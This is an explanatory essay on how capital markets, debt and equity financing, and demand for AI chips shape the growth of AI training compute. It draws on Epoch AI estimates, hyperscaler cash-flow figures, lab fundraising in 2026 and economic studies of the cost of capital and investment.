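# How capital markets and demand for AI chips affect the pace of AI progress

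## How money and chips enter AI progress

Artificial intelligence has improved over the past fifteen years in large part because developers trained their systems with ever more computing power, which costs money. AI forecasters therefore often claim that capital markets (where companies raise money through shares, bonds and loans) and demand for specialised chips help set the pace of AI progress. On this view, a boom brings capable systems sooner and a crash delays them. The view is plausible, but it combines several claims, and each depends on a series of events that could fail at more than one step.

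A company gets money by selling shares, borrowing or charging customers. It spends the money on accelerators, which are chips built for the parallel arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs, and on the data centres that house them. Spending on long-lived assets like these is called capital expenditure, or capex. The data centres supply compute, meaning an amount of calculation, which the company splits between training new models, trying out research ideas and serving customers. If the training and research go well, the next model can do more.

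The company that buys a chip is often not the one that trains a model on it. Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable models. Hyperscalers are the very large cloud companies: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and, in some counts, Oracle. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimates that those five held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

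Researchers measure the compute used in a single training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication. They usually measure a stock of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (the company's flagship chip of 2022) that would provide the same computing power. Capability is harder to measure. One common metric is the time horizon, devised by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human would need.

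### Which part of the growth money can move

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP and $2 million of computing to train. It estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million. Training compute therefore rose about 1,600-fold, because spending rose 250-fold and each dollar bought about 6.5 times as much computation.

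The wider trend is similar. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (November 2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year. The difference comes from better value for money, as the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023.

Longer training runs also contribute, and the cost figure hides them. A lab that keeps a cluster of chips busy for six months instead of three uses up twice as much of the cluster's working life, so it bears about twice the cost for twice the compute without buying a single extra chip. Run length has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, Epoch AI finds. If the cost figure charges each run for its share of the cluster's life, as Epoch AI's older cost series does, then spending on the clusters themselves has grown about 2.5-fold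 a year, and the parts multiply back to roughly the total:

2.5 (spending on the cluster) × 1.49 (compute per dollar) × 1.4 (length of run) ≈ 5.2

Spending accounts for about 56% of the growth, compute per dollar for 24% and longer runs for 20%, using logarithms so that the shares of multiplied factors add up. These shares are rough because the rates cover different years, the 49% figure describes the whole chip market rather than frontier labs in particular, and outsiders have had little data on closed models since early 2025.

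Among 63 frontier models released since 2018, Epoch AI found that the number of chips in a training run grew 1.69-fold a year, the speed of each chip 1.41-fold and the length of the run 1.53-fold. The number of chips therefore accounts for only about 40% of the growth in training compute, but that share understates the effect of spending, because faster chips also cost more. The price of Nvidia's flagship chip rose from $5,700 in 2016 to $34,000 in 2022, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, though the newer chip did seventeen times as much calculation per dollar.

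Finance directly affects the spending term. It can raise compute per dollar only slowly, by making better chips worth designing, and it can hardly change run length at all. Epoch AI took a similar approach when projecting how many very large models companies will train. It varied investment in the largest run across scenarios but held price-performance and run length fixed.

Lengthening training runs will probably stop adding to compute growth soon. A run that goes on too long wastes money, because a lab that had waited could have started with better chips and algorithms. Epoch AI puts the sensible maximum at about nine months and expects frontier labs to reach it around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. After that, the same growth in spending would increase compute about 3.7-fold a year. To keep compute growing fivefold a year, labs would have to increase their spending on clusters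 about 3.4-fold every year, so their funders would have to supply considerably more money.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, once argued that the growth of training compute "cannot be sustained for long", partly because training is expensive and chips are scarce. Compute had grown 600,000-fold between 2012 and 2020, or about 5.3-fold a year, and it has grown about fivefold a year since. Companies have been willing to pay 250 times as much for a training run as GPT-3's cost, which is a reason to take finance seriously as a cause of AI progress and to distrust confident claims about where the ceiling lies.

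### Three separate claims

The claim about investment flows is that firms buy more compute because outsiders supply the money. The sums are large. Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026) reported in June that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had raised $255 billion in shares and debt since the start of the year, more than twice the total for all of 2025. It is less clear whether those five companies needed the money to build.

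Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, so it could not have paid for the programme out of its sales at the time. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind the programme, $34.5 billion of it for Google TPU systems that Anthropic leases and about $15.2 billion for five data centres.

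Speculative wealth is purchasing power that comes from rising asset prices rather than from sales or wages. The claim is that people and firms whose shares or tokens have gone up spend some of the gain on AI. Some investment flows come from speculative wealth, such as profits from a cryptocurrency rally put into an AI lab, but others don't depend on a boom, such as savings moved into the lab from government bonds. For the claim to hold, the owner has to sell the asset or borrow against it, choose AI over everything else on offer, and fund something that nobody else would have funded.

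Demand for chips also affects AI progress, because orders change how many chips the industry makes, what they cost and how good they become. The buyers don't have to be AI companies, since people who play video games also buy GPUs. TSMC of Taiwan makes nearly all leading AI chips, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory that goes into them. None of these firms can expand quickly, so a surge of orders may do little at first except raise prices. Over a longer period, the same orders help pay for new factories and better designs. A boom in some other use of the chips could therefore slow AI progress at first but speed it up years later.

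### What happens to $10 billion

Suppose a frontier lab raises $10 billion. Anthropic's projections for 2025, which Epoch AI takes from press reports, implied that it would spend about that much in total that year ($9.7 billion). By the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic was spending nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in three months.

The lab uses some of the money to pay staff or repay a loan, or keeps it as cash. Chips and computing time account for 54% to 62% of spending at the AI companies for which Epoch AI has a breakdown, so roughly $6 billion would go to compute.

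At 2025 prices, a lab with $6 billion could rent roughly 375,000 H100-equivalents for a year. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that the company's available compute grew that year from about 400,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents. This implies a rental price of roughly $16,000 per H100-equivalent per year. GPU rental prices then rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. At the higher price, the lab could rent about 290,000, and the price may rise again if its rivals raise money in the same month.

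The chips also need a building and a power connection. Owning a typical one-gigawatt data centre would require the lab to spend about $38 billion upfront and wait about two years. Its entire $10 billion would pay for roughly a quarter of such a site. Renting is quicker if someone has spare capacity.

Once the machines are running, serving customers may use most of their capacity. Customers' fees help pay for the next round of chips, but this leaves less capacity for training the next model.

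A bigger training run does not guarantee a more capable model. Even a successful run may only help a lagging lab catch up with its rivals, without advancing the frontier. Progress also depends on methods. On Epoch AI's capability index, which combines results from many benchmarks, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without that technique improved by 6 points a year. A sudden increase in training compute is unlikely to explain the faster progress, because Epoch AI fits the growth of training compute since 2020 with a single rate. However, reasoning models do use more compute when they answer.

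### Level, signal and counterfactual

Even if every link holds, there is room to argue about what the $10 billion did to the pace of progress.

A one-time investment raises a lab's compute without making it grow faster afterward. Frontier training compute doubles about every five months, so a lab that uses new money to double its compute once gets five months ahead of its old path and stays five months ahead. To raise the growth rate, the lab would need its budget to grow by a larger factor every year.

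The world's stock of AI compute keeps growing when annual chip spending stays flat, but much more slowly than it did in 2025. Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of that year, and Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled during it, so about 13 million of them were new. If annual spending had then stayed at its 2025 level, each dollar had bought 49% more compute every year, and nobody had scrapped a chip, the stock would still have doubled in 2026, then grown about 1.7-fold in 2027 and 1.6-fold in 2028.

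Investment also follows AI progress, so it can be a sign of progress as well as a possible cause. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026. Models good enough to triple a company's sales would attract investors even if the investment did nothing to improve the next model. A simultaneous rise in share prices and capabilities is therefore weak evidence that markets are driving progress. Timing can help a little in separating cause from effect. Lenders arranged much of Anthropic's debt in early 2026, before its revenue jumped, so the jump cannot explain the loans, though the lenders' expectation of it could.

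The hardest comparison is with a world in which the lab never raised the $10 billion. The gross effect of the money is everything it paid for, but the counterfactual effect is only the part that would not have happened otherwise. That part can be far smaller, because the lab might have borrowed instead, or waited a few months and paid out of revenue, or another company might have taken the same chips. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of the neighbouring Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. This was a large gain for Anthropic, but the deal itself added no chips to the world's stock and left xAI with that much less for its own models. Its effect on frontier progress therefore depends on whether Anthropic uses the machines better than xAI would have.

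Many more transfers like this one are possible. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. But Epoch AI calculates that if leading labs keep quadrupling their compute each year while the world's stock triples, two labs that start with a fifth of the total will hold about 80% of it within five years. After that, extra money could speed them up only by increasing chip production.

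## Where the money for AI computing comes from

Investment flows can set the pace of AI progress only if the companies buying compute depend on outside money. The largest buyers, the hyperscalers, used to pay for data centres mostly with income from advertising, online shopping and software. FactSet (2026), a financial data company, describes their capex as almost fully self-funded until about the start of 2025. They now also sell shares, issue bonds and rent buildings that others borrowed money to build. Frontier labs and smaller cloud companies have always needed outside money, and some of it now comes from their chip suppliers.

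### Cash from existing businesses

Operating cash flow is the cash a business generates before any investment spending. A company that buys chips with it doesn't have to persuade a lender, and its own shareholders bear the loss if the chips turn out to be a waste. Whatever remains after capital expenditure is free cash flow. A company with negative free cash flow has to run down its savings, borrow or sell shares.

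In June 2026 Epoch AI compared capex with operating cash flow at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, using quarterly figures from the companies' regulatory filings. It fitted a constant growth rate to each series from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, and found that capex had grown about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%. If those trends continued, capex would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

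The crossing date is uncertain. Starting the cash-flow trend at a different quarter can move the crossing anywhere from the second to the fourth quarter of 2026, and adjusting for the seasons delays it by about a quarter because Amazon collects much of its cash at the end of the year. The method also assumes that AI spending won't change how fast cash comes in, though the companies are spending because they expect it to. It also leaves out finance leases, which commit a company to years of payments but require little cash at signing.

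Still, capex overtook cash flow at about the time Epoch AI expected. In *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years*, Murugaboopathy (2026) calculated from company reports and market data that the five companies generated $542.9 billion in cash and spent $556.9 billion on capex in the first nine months of 2026. This was the first time capex exceeded cash flow in figures going back to 2011. Both also grew faster than their trends, with capex doubling from a year earlier and cash flow rising 29%.

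The third quarter was much worse than the nine-month total suggests. The table combines figures from Murugaboopathy and from 王 (2026, *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*) with the dates when each company's capex would overtake its cash flow, according to Epoch AI's trends.

| Company | Capex, Q3 2026 | Free cash flow, Q3 2026 | Crossing on Epoch AI's trends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $75.9 billion | −$33.5 billion | about mid-2026 |
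| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion | Q1 2027 |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion | Q3 2027 |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion, including finance leases | +$18.6 billion | Q3 2028 |

Oracle had crossed already. Its capex reached 174% of operating cash flow in its 2026 financial year, up from 47% four years earlier, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech’s AI spending is catching up with its cash flow* (2026). Alphabet and Meta crossed earlier than their trends implied, though one quarter is not much to go on. Alphabet's cash flow suffered from a $5.2 billion European Union fine and from a build-up of unsold TPUs. (Without the fine it would still have been negative.)

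Over the nine months, the five companies' shortfall was $14 billion, or 2.5% of capex. They also paid $50.6 billion to shareholders, so they had to find about $65 billion from savings, borrowing or share sales. They would have needed far more if they hadn't cut share buybacks (purchases of their own shares, which return cash to investors) from $81.8 billion to $13.6 billion. They have little room to reduce payouts further, since most of what remains is dividends, which companies are very reluctant to cut.

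In the third quarter, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together were $45 billion short of covering their $162 billion of capex, a gap of about 28%. Microsoft had a surplus, but it didn't cover the other companies' shortfall. So the hyperscalers' dependence on outside money was small for 2026 as a whole but growing rapidly by the autumn.

### Shares and bonds

A company that sells new shares never has to repay the buyers. If the investment fails, they share the loss with the existing shareholders, who now own a smaller percentage of the company. Alphabet raised $84.75 billion this way in June 2026, the largest share sale ever by a company already on the stock market. According to FactSet, $40 billion of that was a programme meant mainly to cover taxes on employees' share awards, so not all of the money appears to be for data centres. Meta has since announced plans to issue $95 billion of securities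 with backing from the chipmakers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

A company has to repay its bonds whether or not the data centre earns anything. Shareholders lose first, and bondholders lose only if the whole company cannot pay. That is unlikely for four of the five hyperscalers, whose total debt is roughly one year's earnings (before interest, tax and depreciation) or less. Oracle owes much more relative to its earnings, largely because it has contracted to build capacity for OpenAI. In July the rating agency S&P cut Oracle's credit rating to one notch above junk.

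FactSet calculates that the five companies' debt rose by an amount equal to 9% of their capex in the 2024 financial year and 32% in the twelve months to mid-2026. Hyperscalers now account for 10% of investment-grade bonds issued worldwide, up from less than 1% in 2024, according to The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*. Borrowers of that size can't rely on one market, and about 30% of the bonds the five issued in 2026 were in currencies other than the dollar, including euros, pounds and yen.

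### Loans against buildings and chips

A company can also use a data centre without owning it or borrowing to build it. Meta is doing this in El Paso, Texas, according to *The AI industry's gigantic debts are making investors nervous* (2026), an October article from The Economist carried by Hindustan Times. A special-purpose vehicle (SPV), a company created for a single deal, owns the site. The asset manager BlackRock holds 80% of the SPV and Meta holds 20%. In August the SPV borrowed $13 billion to build ten data centres, which Meta agreed to rent for 20 years.

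Meta's rent repays the lenders, so their risk is mostly that Meta becomes insolvent. If Meta stopped paying, it and BlackRock would lose their stakes before the lenders lost anything. The debt isn't on Meta's balance sheet, and it reduces Meta's cash flow only gradually, through rent. Comparisons of capex with cash flow therefore leave out much of the outside money in the build-out. The five biggest cloud companies have signed leases worth a further $1.2 trillion that haven't started yet, and have committed another $1.5 trillion to suppliers.

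Much of the lending behind these deals is private credit, meaning loans that investment funds make directly instead of through a bank or the public bond market. The money often comes ultimately from people's savings. For example, Pimco, a bond-fund manager, bought $18 billion of the $27 billion of debt for Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana, then sold parts of it to investors such as pension funds and insurers.

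Lenders can take the chips as security, as in the $34.5 billion loan for Anthropic's TPUs. An SPV borrows the money in about 16 stages as the machines arrive, buys them and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments go to the lenders. Broadcom, which helps make the TPUs, guarantees the $30 billion of senior debt, though its liability is reportedly capped at $29 billion. Some of the senior lenders receive 5.75% interest. The lenders of the other $4.5 billion have no guarantee and, according to Epoch AI, are repaid last, so they receive 8.5%.

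Suppose Anthropic stopped paying while the SPV owed the full $34.5 billion, and the machines sold for $20 billion. The senior lenders would take all $20 billion, and the junior lenders would lose their entire $4.5 billion. Broadcom would lose the most, even though it had lent nothing, because it would pay the senior lenders the $10 billion they were still owed.

Chips are hard to lend against because they age fast and nobody knows what a five-year-old chip will sell for. Mondaq argues that lenders should therefore charge more and lend for shorter periods than they would against an office building. FactSet finds that rents and second-hand prices have held up well so far, even for Nvidia chips launched three to six years ago. But those prices reflect a shortage of compute. If demand for AI fell far enough to bankrupt a large lab, its chips would also lose value, just when lenders had to sell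 them.

Neoclouds, smaller firms such as CoreWeave that rent out accelerators, are the most exposed to this. Ten of them are publicly traded, and only two of those are profitable. Together the ten owe $100 billion, three times their annual revenue. Most of them could not have bought their chips without lenders.

### Suppliers that fund their customers

Broadcom backed Anthropic's loan because the loan pays for products that Broadcom helps make. Nvidia does the same on a larger scale, guaranteeing as much as $300 billion of its customers' debts. Suppliers also buy shares in their customers. Nvidia has invested about $30 billion in OpenAI, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*. Critics call such deals circular because the supplier's money comes back to it as revenue.

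The International Monetary Fund (IMF) reviewed 14 of these deals, all made since 2023. Its *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) puts them at about $300 billion of equity investment and $650 billion of debt, in exchange for $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue. Realtid's *IMF* reports that most of the equity investments came from hyperscalers and went to financially weaker AI companies that promised to buy chips and cloud services.

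Adding this $950 billion to the other totals would be a mistake, because the deals span several years and some of the debt is probably also included in counts of bonds and loans. The circular deals still provide real compute. When a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a lab and the lab spends it on chips, the chipmaker has in effect sold the chips for shares. If the lab fails and the shares become worthless, the chipmaker has in effect given the chips away.

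The IMF worries that if a lab got into trouble, several losses would happen at once. Its supplier would lose future sales and the value of its stake in the lab, and the debt in the deal would also lose value. In October 2025, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, then the IMF's chief economist, was less worried, arguing that equity mainly financed the boom and that a correction need not spread through the financial system. But debt makes up more than two-thirds of the money in the 14 deals the IMF has now reviewed.

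### How much AI companies have borrowed

The Economist's October article also counts the debt that AI companies and their suppliers had issued so far in 2026.

| Borrower | Debt issued in 2026, to October |
|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta | $214 billion |
| SoftBank and SpaceX | $91 billion |
| Nvidia and others in the chip supply chain | $84 billion |
| Special-purpose vehicles for data centres | $79 billion |
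| Ten listed neoclouds | $57 billion |
| Oracle | $25 billion |
| Makers of data-centre equipment and US electricity utilities (the remainder) | about $300 billion |
| Total | nearly $850 billion |

The total is roughly four times what the same companies issued in 2023. It is also much more than lenders have provided for buying compute. Utilities and equipment makers account for about a third of it, and utilities would have borrowed some money even without AI. The firms that build, rent or finance AI data centres borrowed about $466 billion, excluding utilities, equipment makers and the chip supply chain.

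The five hyperscalers borrowed $239 billion, nearly four times the $65 billion by which their capex and payouts had exceeded their cash flow by September. The rest must have gone on things like repaying old debt, building up cash or buying stakes in other companies. FactSet suggests that one reason to borrow early was that Anthropic and OpenAI were about to ask the same investors for enormous sums.

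JPMorgan expects the world to spend around $5.5 trillion on AI infrastructure between now and 2030, with about three-quarters of it, or $4.1 trillion, coming from debt. That is roughly $1 trillion of borrowing a year. Such forecasts depend heavily on what the forecaster counts. Mondaq cites another JPMorgan projection, for AI and data-centre financing over five years, of only about $300 billion a year.

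### The frontier labs

In November, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's spending on compute had grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent nearly $10 billion, more than in the first half of that year. OpenAI was due to spend about $50 billion in 2026, according to Epoch AI.

Anthropic's customers now cover almost all of its running costs. Its revenue was nearly $4.6 billion in all of 2025 and $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026). In the third quarter, it had revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). The year before, Anthropic had spent more than two dollars for every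 dollar it earned.

In November, Anthropic held the largest initial public offering (IPO, a company's first sale of shares to the public) on record. The total was $107.3 billion, including a $26 billion private sale to companies such as Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. WKNO's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026) reports that the founders sold 23 million of the shares, worth about $1.9 billion at the offer price, so the company received roughly $105 billion before fees. If Anthropic's compute bill kept quadrupling every year and customers paid nothing, the money would last about a year.

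Anthropic has committed to spend nearly $900 billion on computing with Amazon, Google and other partners, about eleven times its annualised revenue of $81 billion at the end of October. The partners must build the capacity first, often with borrowed money, so even a lab that breaks even can depend on credit. Anthropic told investors that if credit became scarce or expensive, capacity could be "delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered".

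OpenAI depends on investors more directly. Its revenue rose about 50% in the third quarter to $10 billion, but its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, excluding $2.6 billion of share-based pay, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. It therefore spent more than $2 for each dollar of revenue, much as Anthropic had in 2025. According to NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026), OpenAI was on course to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, about 80% more than its February forecast, and its annualised revenue had stayed at around $50 billion since September, about 20% below its internal fourth-quarter target.

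OpenAI raised $122 billion in March at a valuation of $852 billion. In September it sought $30 billion more at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investor interest fell short and it lowered its target to at most $20 billion at $1.25 trillion (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026). Reports differ on how much it has secured. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, gives $11 billion, while Asianet Newsable cites a CNBC figure of $15 billion. OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO in June but has delayed the listing until the first half of 2027.

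Within a few weeks, investors gave one lab more than $100 billion and another less than it asked for. Capital was still generally available, though lenders had become warier of the weakest AI borrowers by the autumn. Investors favored the lab whose sales were growing faster, which needed the money less to cover its running costs.

### Credit or revenue

The build-out of AI computing may now depend on borrowing and would stall without it. Or companies may need to borrow only for a short time, until revenue from AI is large enough to fund the build-out.

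Revenue has grown fast. In the third quarter, sales rose 39% from a year earlier at Amazon's cloud business, 48% at Microsoft's Azure and 103% at Google Cloud. Microsoft's commercial customers have signed contracts for $677 billion of future business, 73% more than a year earlier. In August, You and Bye observed that hardly any company had ever grown as fast as OpenAI and Anthropic at a similar size.

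However, some of that cloud revenue comes from investors rather than users of AI. When OpenAI raises money and spends it on renting computers, the cloud company counts the payment as revenue. FactSet lists reliance on OpenAI and Anthropic as a weakness across the hyperscalers. The two labs' sales came to about $27 billion in the third quarter, while Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent about $207 billion on capex. This comparison overstates the gap, because the hyperscalers have AI revenue of their own and the data centres will last for years. Even so, the labs' sales would have to be several times larger to support investment on this scale. Demand may also be softening. AI spending by American businesses that use Ramp's corporate cards has been flat since July.

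Epoch AI takes Anthropic's loans as evidence that a shortage of finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. The loans are good evidence for this, since lenders committed much of the money before Anthropic's revenue jumped. Microsoft's cut to its 2026 capex plan, from $175 billion to $170 billion, is also consistent with this view, because *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) attributes the cut to other companies delivering capacity late. But Anthropic still needed the money. Lenders were generous in early 2026, which is why finance wasn't holding the company back, and its plans would have looked very different had they refused.

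Whether the hyperscalers can fund their capex from their own cash flow depends mostly on how fast they want to grow. Annualized, the five companies' figures for the first nine months of 2026 come to about $724 billion of operating cash flow and $743 billion of capex. If both followed Epoch AI's trends for another year, cash flow would reach about $890 billion and capex about $1.26 trillion. The companies would then have to cover almost 30% of capex from savings or outside funding, even if they paid shareholders nothing. If capex stayed flat and cash flow still grew, they would have nearly $150 billion left over.

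Forecasters disagree about which path is closer to what will happen. Estimates FactSet collected in July had capex passing $900 billion only in the 2028 financial year. By then, cash flow growing at 23% a year would more than cover it. But analysts have repeatedly raised such estimates, and 王 reports that by October the industry expected about $1.3 trillion in 2027. S&P expects six large builders, including Oracle and SpaceX, to have negative free cash flow in both 2026 and 2027 and to recover only around 2029.

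Without new lenders, the hyperscalers as a group could keep building at roughly the 2026 rate, but they could not keep raising capex by 70% a year. Oracle, OpenAI and most neoclouds need outside money just to maintain their current spending.

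## When share prices and interest rates change what gets built

Some AI companies depend on outside money, so the return that shareholders and lenders require, called the cost of capital, could affect how much these companies build. When investors become more enthusiastic about AI, they accept a lower return, so companies can fund projects that weren't worthwhile before. On this argument, rising AI share prices lead to more data centres, more compute and faster progress, while a crash or a rise in interest rates has the opposite effect.

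Higher share prices affect the pace of AI progress only if they make capital cheaper, companies respond by investing more, and the extra investment is large enough to matter.

### How a share price affects the cost of capital

Suppose a company earns $5 a share every year and investors pay $50 for each share, a return of 10%. If they become more enthusiastic and pay $62.50 for the same earnings, they accept a return of 8%. The company can now benefit its existing shareholders by selling new shares to fund a project that returns 9%, which would have left them worse off at the old price.

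The price could also have reached $62.50 because earnings rose to $6.25. Investors would still earn 10%, so the cost of capital wouldn't have changed. The company might well invest more, but only because its business had improved. A rising share price alone therefore doesn't show that the cost of capital has fallen.

The economist James Tobin related share prices to investment through a ratio he called q. *Fundamental Value and Market Value* (Brainard, Shapiro and Shoven, 1990) describes q as the market value of assets divided by the cost of replacing them. If investors value a cloud company at $15 billion and its buildings and chips would cost $10 billion to replace, its q is 1.5. Another dollar spent on the same equipment should then add about $1.50 to the company's value. If q is below 1, buying an existing company is cheaper than building a new one.

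The ratio is much less useful for a frontier lab. Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion while renting most of its chips, so its q would be very high. But investors were mostly paying for its models, staff and customers, so the valuation is weak evidence about whether one more data centre would pay for itself.

### The yearly cost of a chip

To see how much interest rates matter, economists calculate the user cost of capital, which is what it costs to own an asset for a year. It is roughly:

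user cost = price × (interest rate + yearly loss of value)

If a $30,000 chip loses 25% of its value each year and the interest rate is 5%, the owner pays $1,500 in interest and loses $7,500 in resale value, for a total of $9,000. At 7%, the interest is $2,100 and the total is $9,600. The interest bill rises by 40%, but the total cost rises by only about 7%.

| Asset | Yearly loss of value | Interest rate | Yearly cost, as a share of price | Rise in yearly cost |
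|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 25% | 5% to 7% | 30% to 32% | 7% |
| Chip | 25% | 10% to 15% | 35% to 40% | 14% |
| Building | 4% | 5% to 7% | 9% to 11% | 22% |

Interest rates matter much more for buildings than for chips. A building loses value slowly, so interest makes up most of its yearly cost. If chips made up two-thirds of the price of a data centre and the building the rest, a rise in interest rates from 5% to 7% would add about 9% to the yearly cost of owning the site. The owner's total costs would rise by a smaller percentage, because they also include electricity and staff.

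If the annual cost of chips rose 7%, a lab with a fixed budget would get about 6% less compute. Training compute at the frontier has grown about fivefold a year, so this would set the lab back about two weeks. A rise in interest rates from 10% to 15% would set it back about a month. The delay would be longer if the lab also cut its budget, which it might do because higher interest rates reduce the present value of revenue that is years away.

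Anthropic's $34.5 billion loan for TPUs illustrates the effect of interest rates. Some of the guaranteed lenders receive 5.75%, while the unguaranteed lenders receive 8.5%. If the TPUs lost 25% of their value a year, paying 8.5% on the entire loan instead of 5.75% would raise their annual cost by about 9%. That is a lot of money, but it is unlikely to stop a company whose compute spending quadruples every year from going ahead.

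### When investors refuse

A lender can charge a risky borrower more interest, but only up to a point. Higher interest makes the borrower more likely to go bankrupt, and the companies most willing to pay it are often the least likely to repay. Past that point, the lender does better by refusing the loan. The borrower then faces a financing constraint, meaning it would invest more if it could raise more money on ordinary terms.

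Being refused credit can do far more damage than paying more for it. If a company wants $10 billion of chips and lenders refuse it $4 billion, it loses 40% of its planned compute, equivalent to nearly four months of growth at the frontier's recent pace. In the table, even a five-percentage-point rise in interest rates reduced the compute a lab could buy with a fixed budget by only about 12%.

*Financing Constraints and Corporate Investment*, by Fazzari, Hubbard and Petersen, criticised economists for assuming that every company can respond to prices in financial markets. It argued that a company's own cash is much cheaper than outside funding, and that some companies have too little access to outside funding to respond to the cost of capital at all. For those companies, cash flow matters more than the interest rate.

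OpenAI's fundraising in the autumn of 2026 shows the difference between raising money at a worse price and raising less of it. When its valuation fell from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, the stake it would have to sell to raise $30 billion grew from about 2.1% of the company to 2.4%, which existing shareholders would hardly have noticed. But OpenAI also lowered its target to at most $20 billion, so it stood to raise at least a third less.

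### Whether companies follow the stock market

Companies tend to invest more after their share prices rise. *The Stock Market and Investment* (Morck, Shleifer and Vishny, 1990) considers four possible reasons. Share prices might reflect prospects that managers already know about, in which case the prices themselves don't affect investment. Managers might rely on share prices for information, some of which turns out to be false. High prices might make it cheaper to raise money. Or managers, afraid of losing their jobs, might do what shareholders want.

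Investors' moods can affect companies' investment in every case except the sideshow. To see how much, Morck and his colleagues tested how well share prices helped predict investment after accounting for each company's business performance. Across 7,950 three-year periods from American company accounts between 1960 and 1987, growth in sales and cash flow explained 20.8% of the variation in companies' investment growth. Adding their earlier share returns raised this to 24.6%.

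The extra 3.8 percentage points are a rough ceiling on how much of the variation in investment came from investors' moods about particular companies. The change at an individual company could still be sizeable, since a share that beat expectations by 30% over three years was associated with about 10% more growth in investment. But investment varied so much for other reasons that the stock market explained little of the variation.

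The ceiling could be too low for an AI boom. If investors overreact to good sales, this method counts some of the effect of their enthusiasm as an effect of the sales. Enthusiasm about AI has risen along with AI revenue. Morck and colleagues' main test also compared companies with one another in the same period, so it would miss much of the effect of a boom that lifted every company at once.

Studies of the whole economy disagree about how much the stock market matters for investment. Barro (1989), in *The Stock Market and Investment*, found that share prices predicted American business investment much better than a measure like q in data going back to 1891, and that they still helped when he included profits. Blanchard, Rhee and Summers (1990), in *The Stock Market, Profit and Investment*, concluded that the market played a limited role once they accounted for fundamentals such as profits.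 Investment has not always followed the market closely. It didn't rise sharply during the stock boom of the late 1920s, and it slowed only briefly after the crash of October 1987.

Part of the disagreement may come from averaging over very different companies. Baker, Stein and Wurgler (2003) argue in *When Does the Market Matter?* that a company with plenty of cash or the ability to borrow easily can fund every worthwhile project whatever its share price, so the price shouldn't affect what it builds. An "equity-dependent" company has to sell shares to fund its next project. If investors undervalue those shares, selling them is a bad deal for the existing owners, so the company may drop a project that would have made money.

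In this model, a company whose shares are overpriced sells as many as it can and keeps the cash it doesn't need, so the overpricing doesn't make it build too much. A boom therefore speeds up investment only at companies that were held back by trouble raising money. Baker and his coauthors note that this changes if investors expect the company to do something concrete with the money. That seems to describe AI labs, which raise money by promising to spend it on compute.

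The paper tested the model on 52,101 yearly records of companies from 1980 to 1999, ranking the companies by how much they seemed to depend on selling shares. Those with little cash, low cash flow, small dividends and a lot of debt ranked high. In the most dependent fifth, each extra dollar of market value went with about 3.3 cents of extra capital expenditure a year, compared with 1.2 cents in the least dependent fifth.

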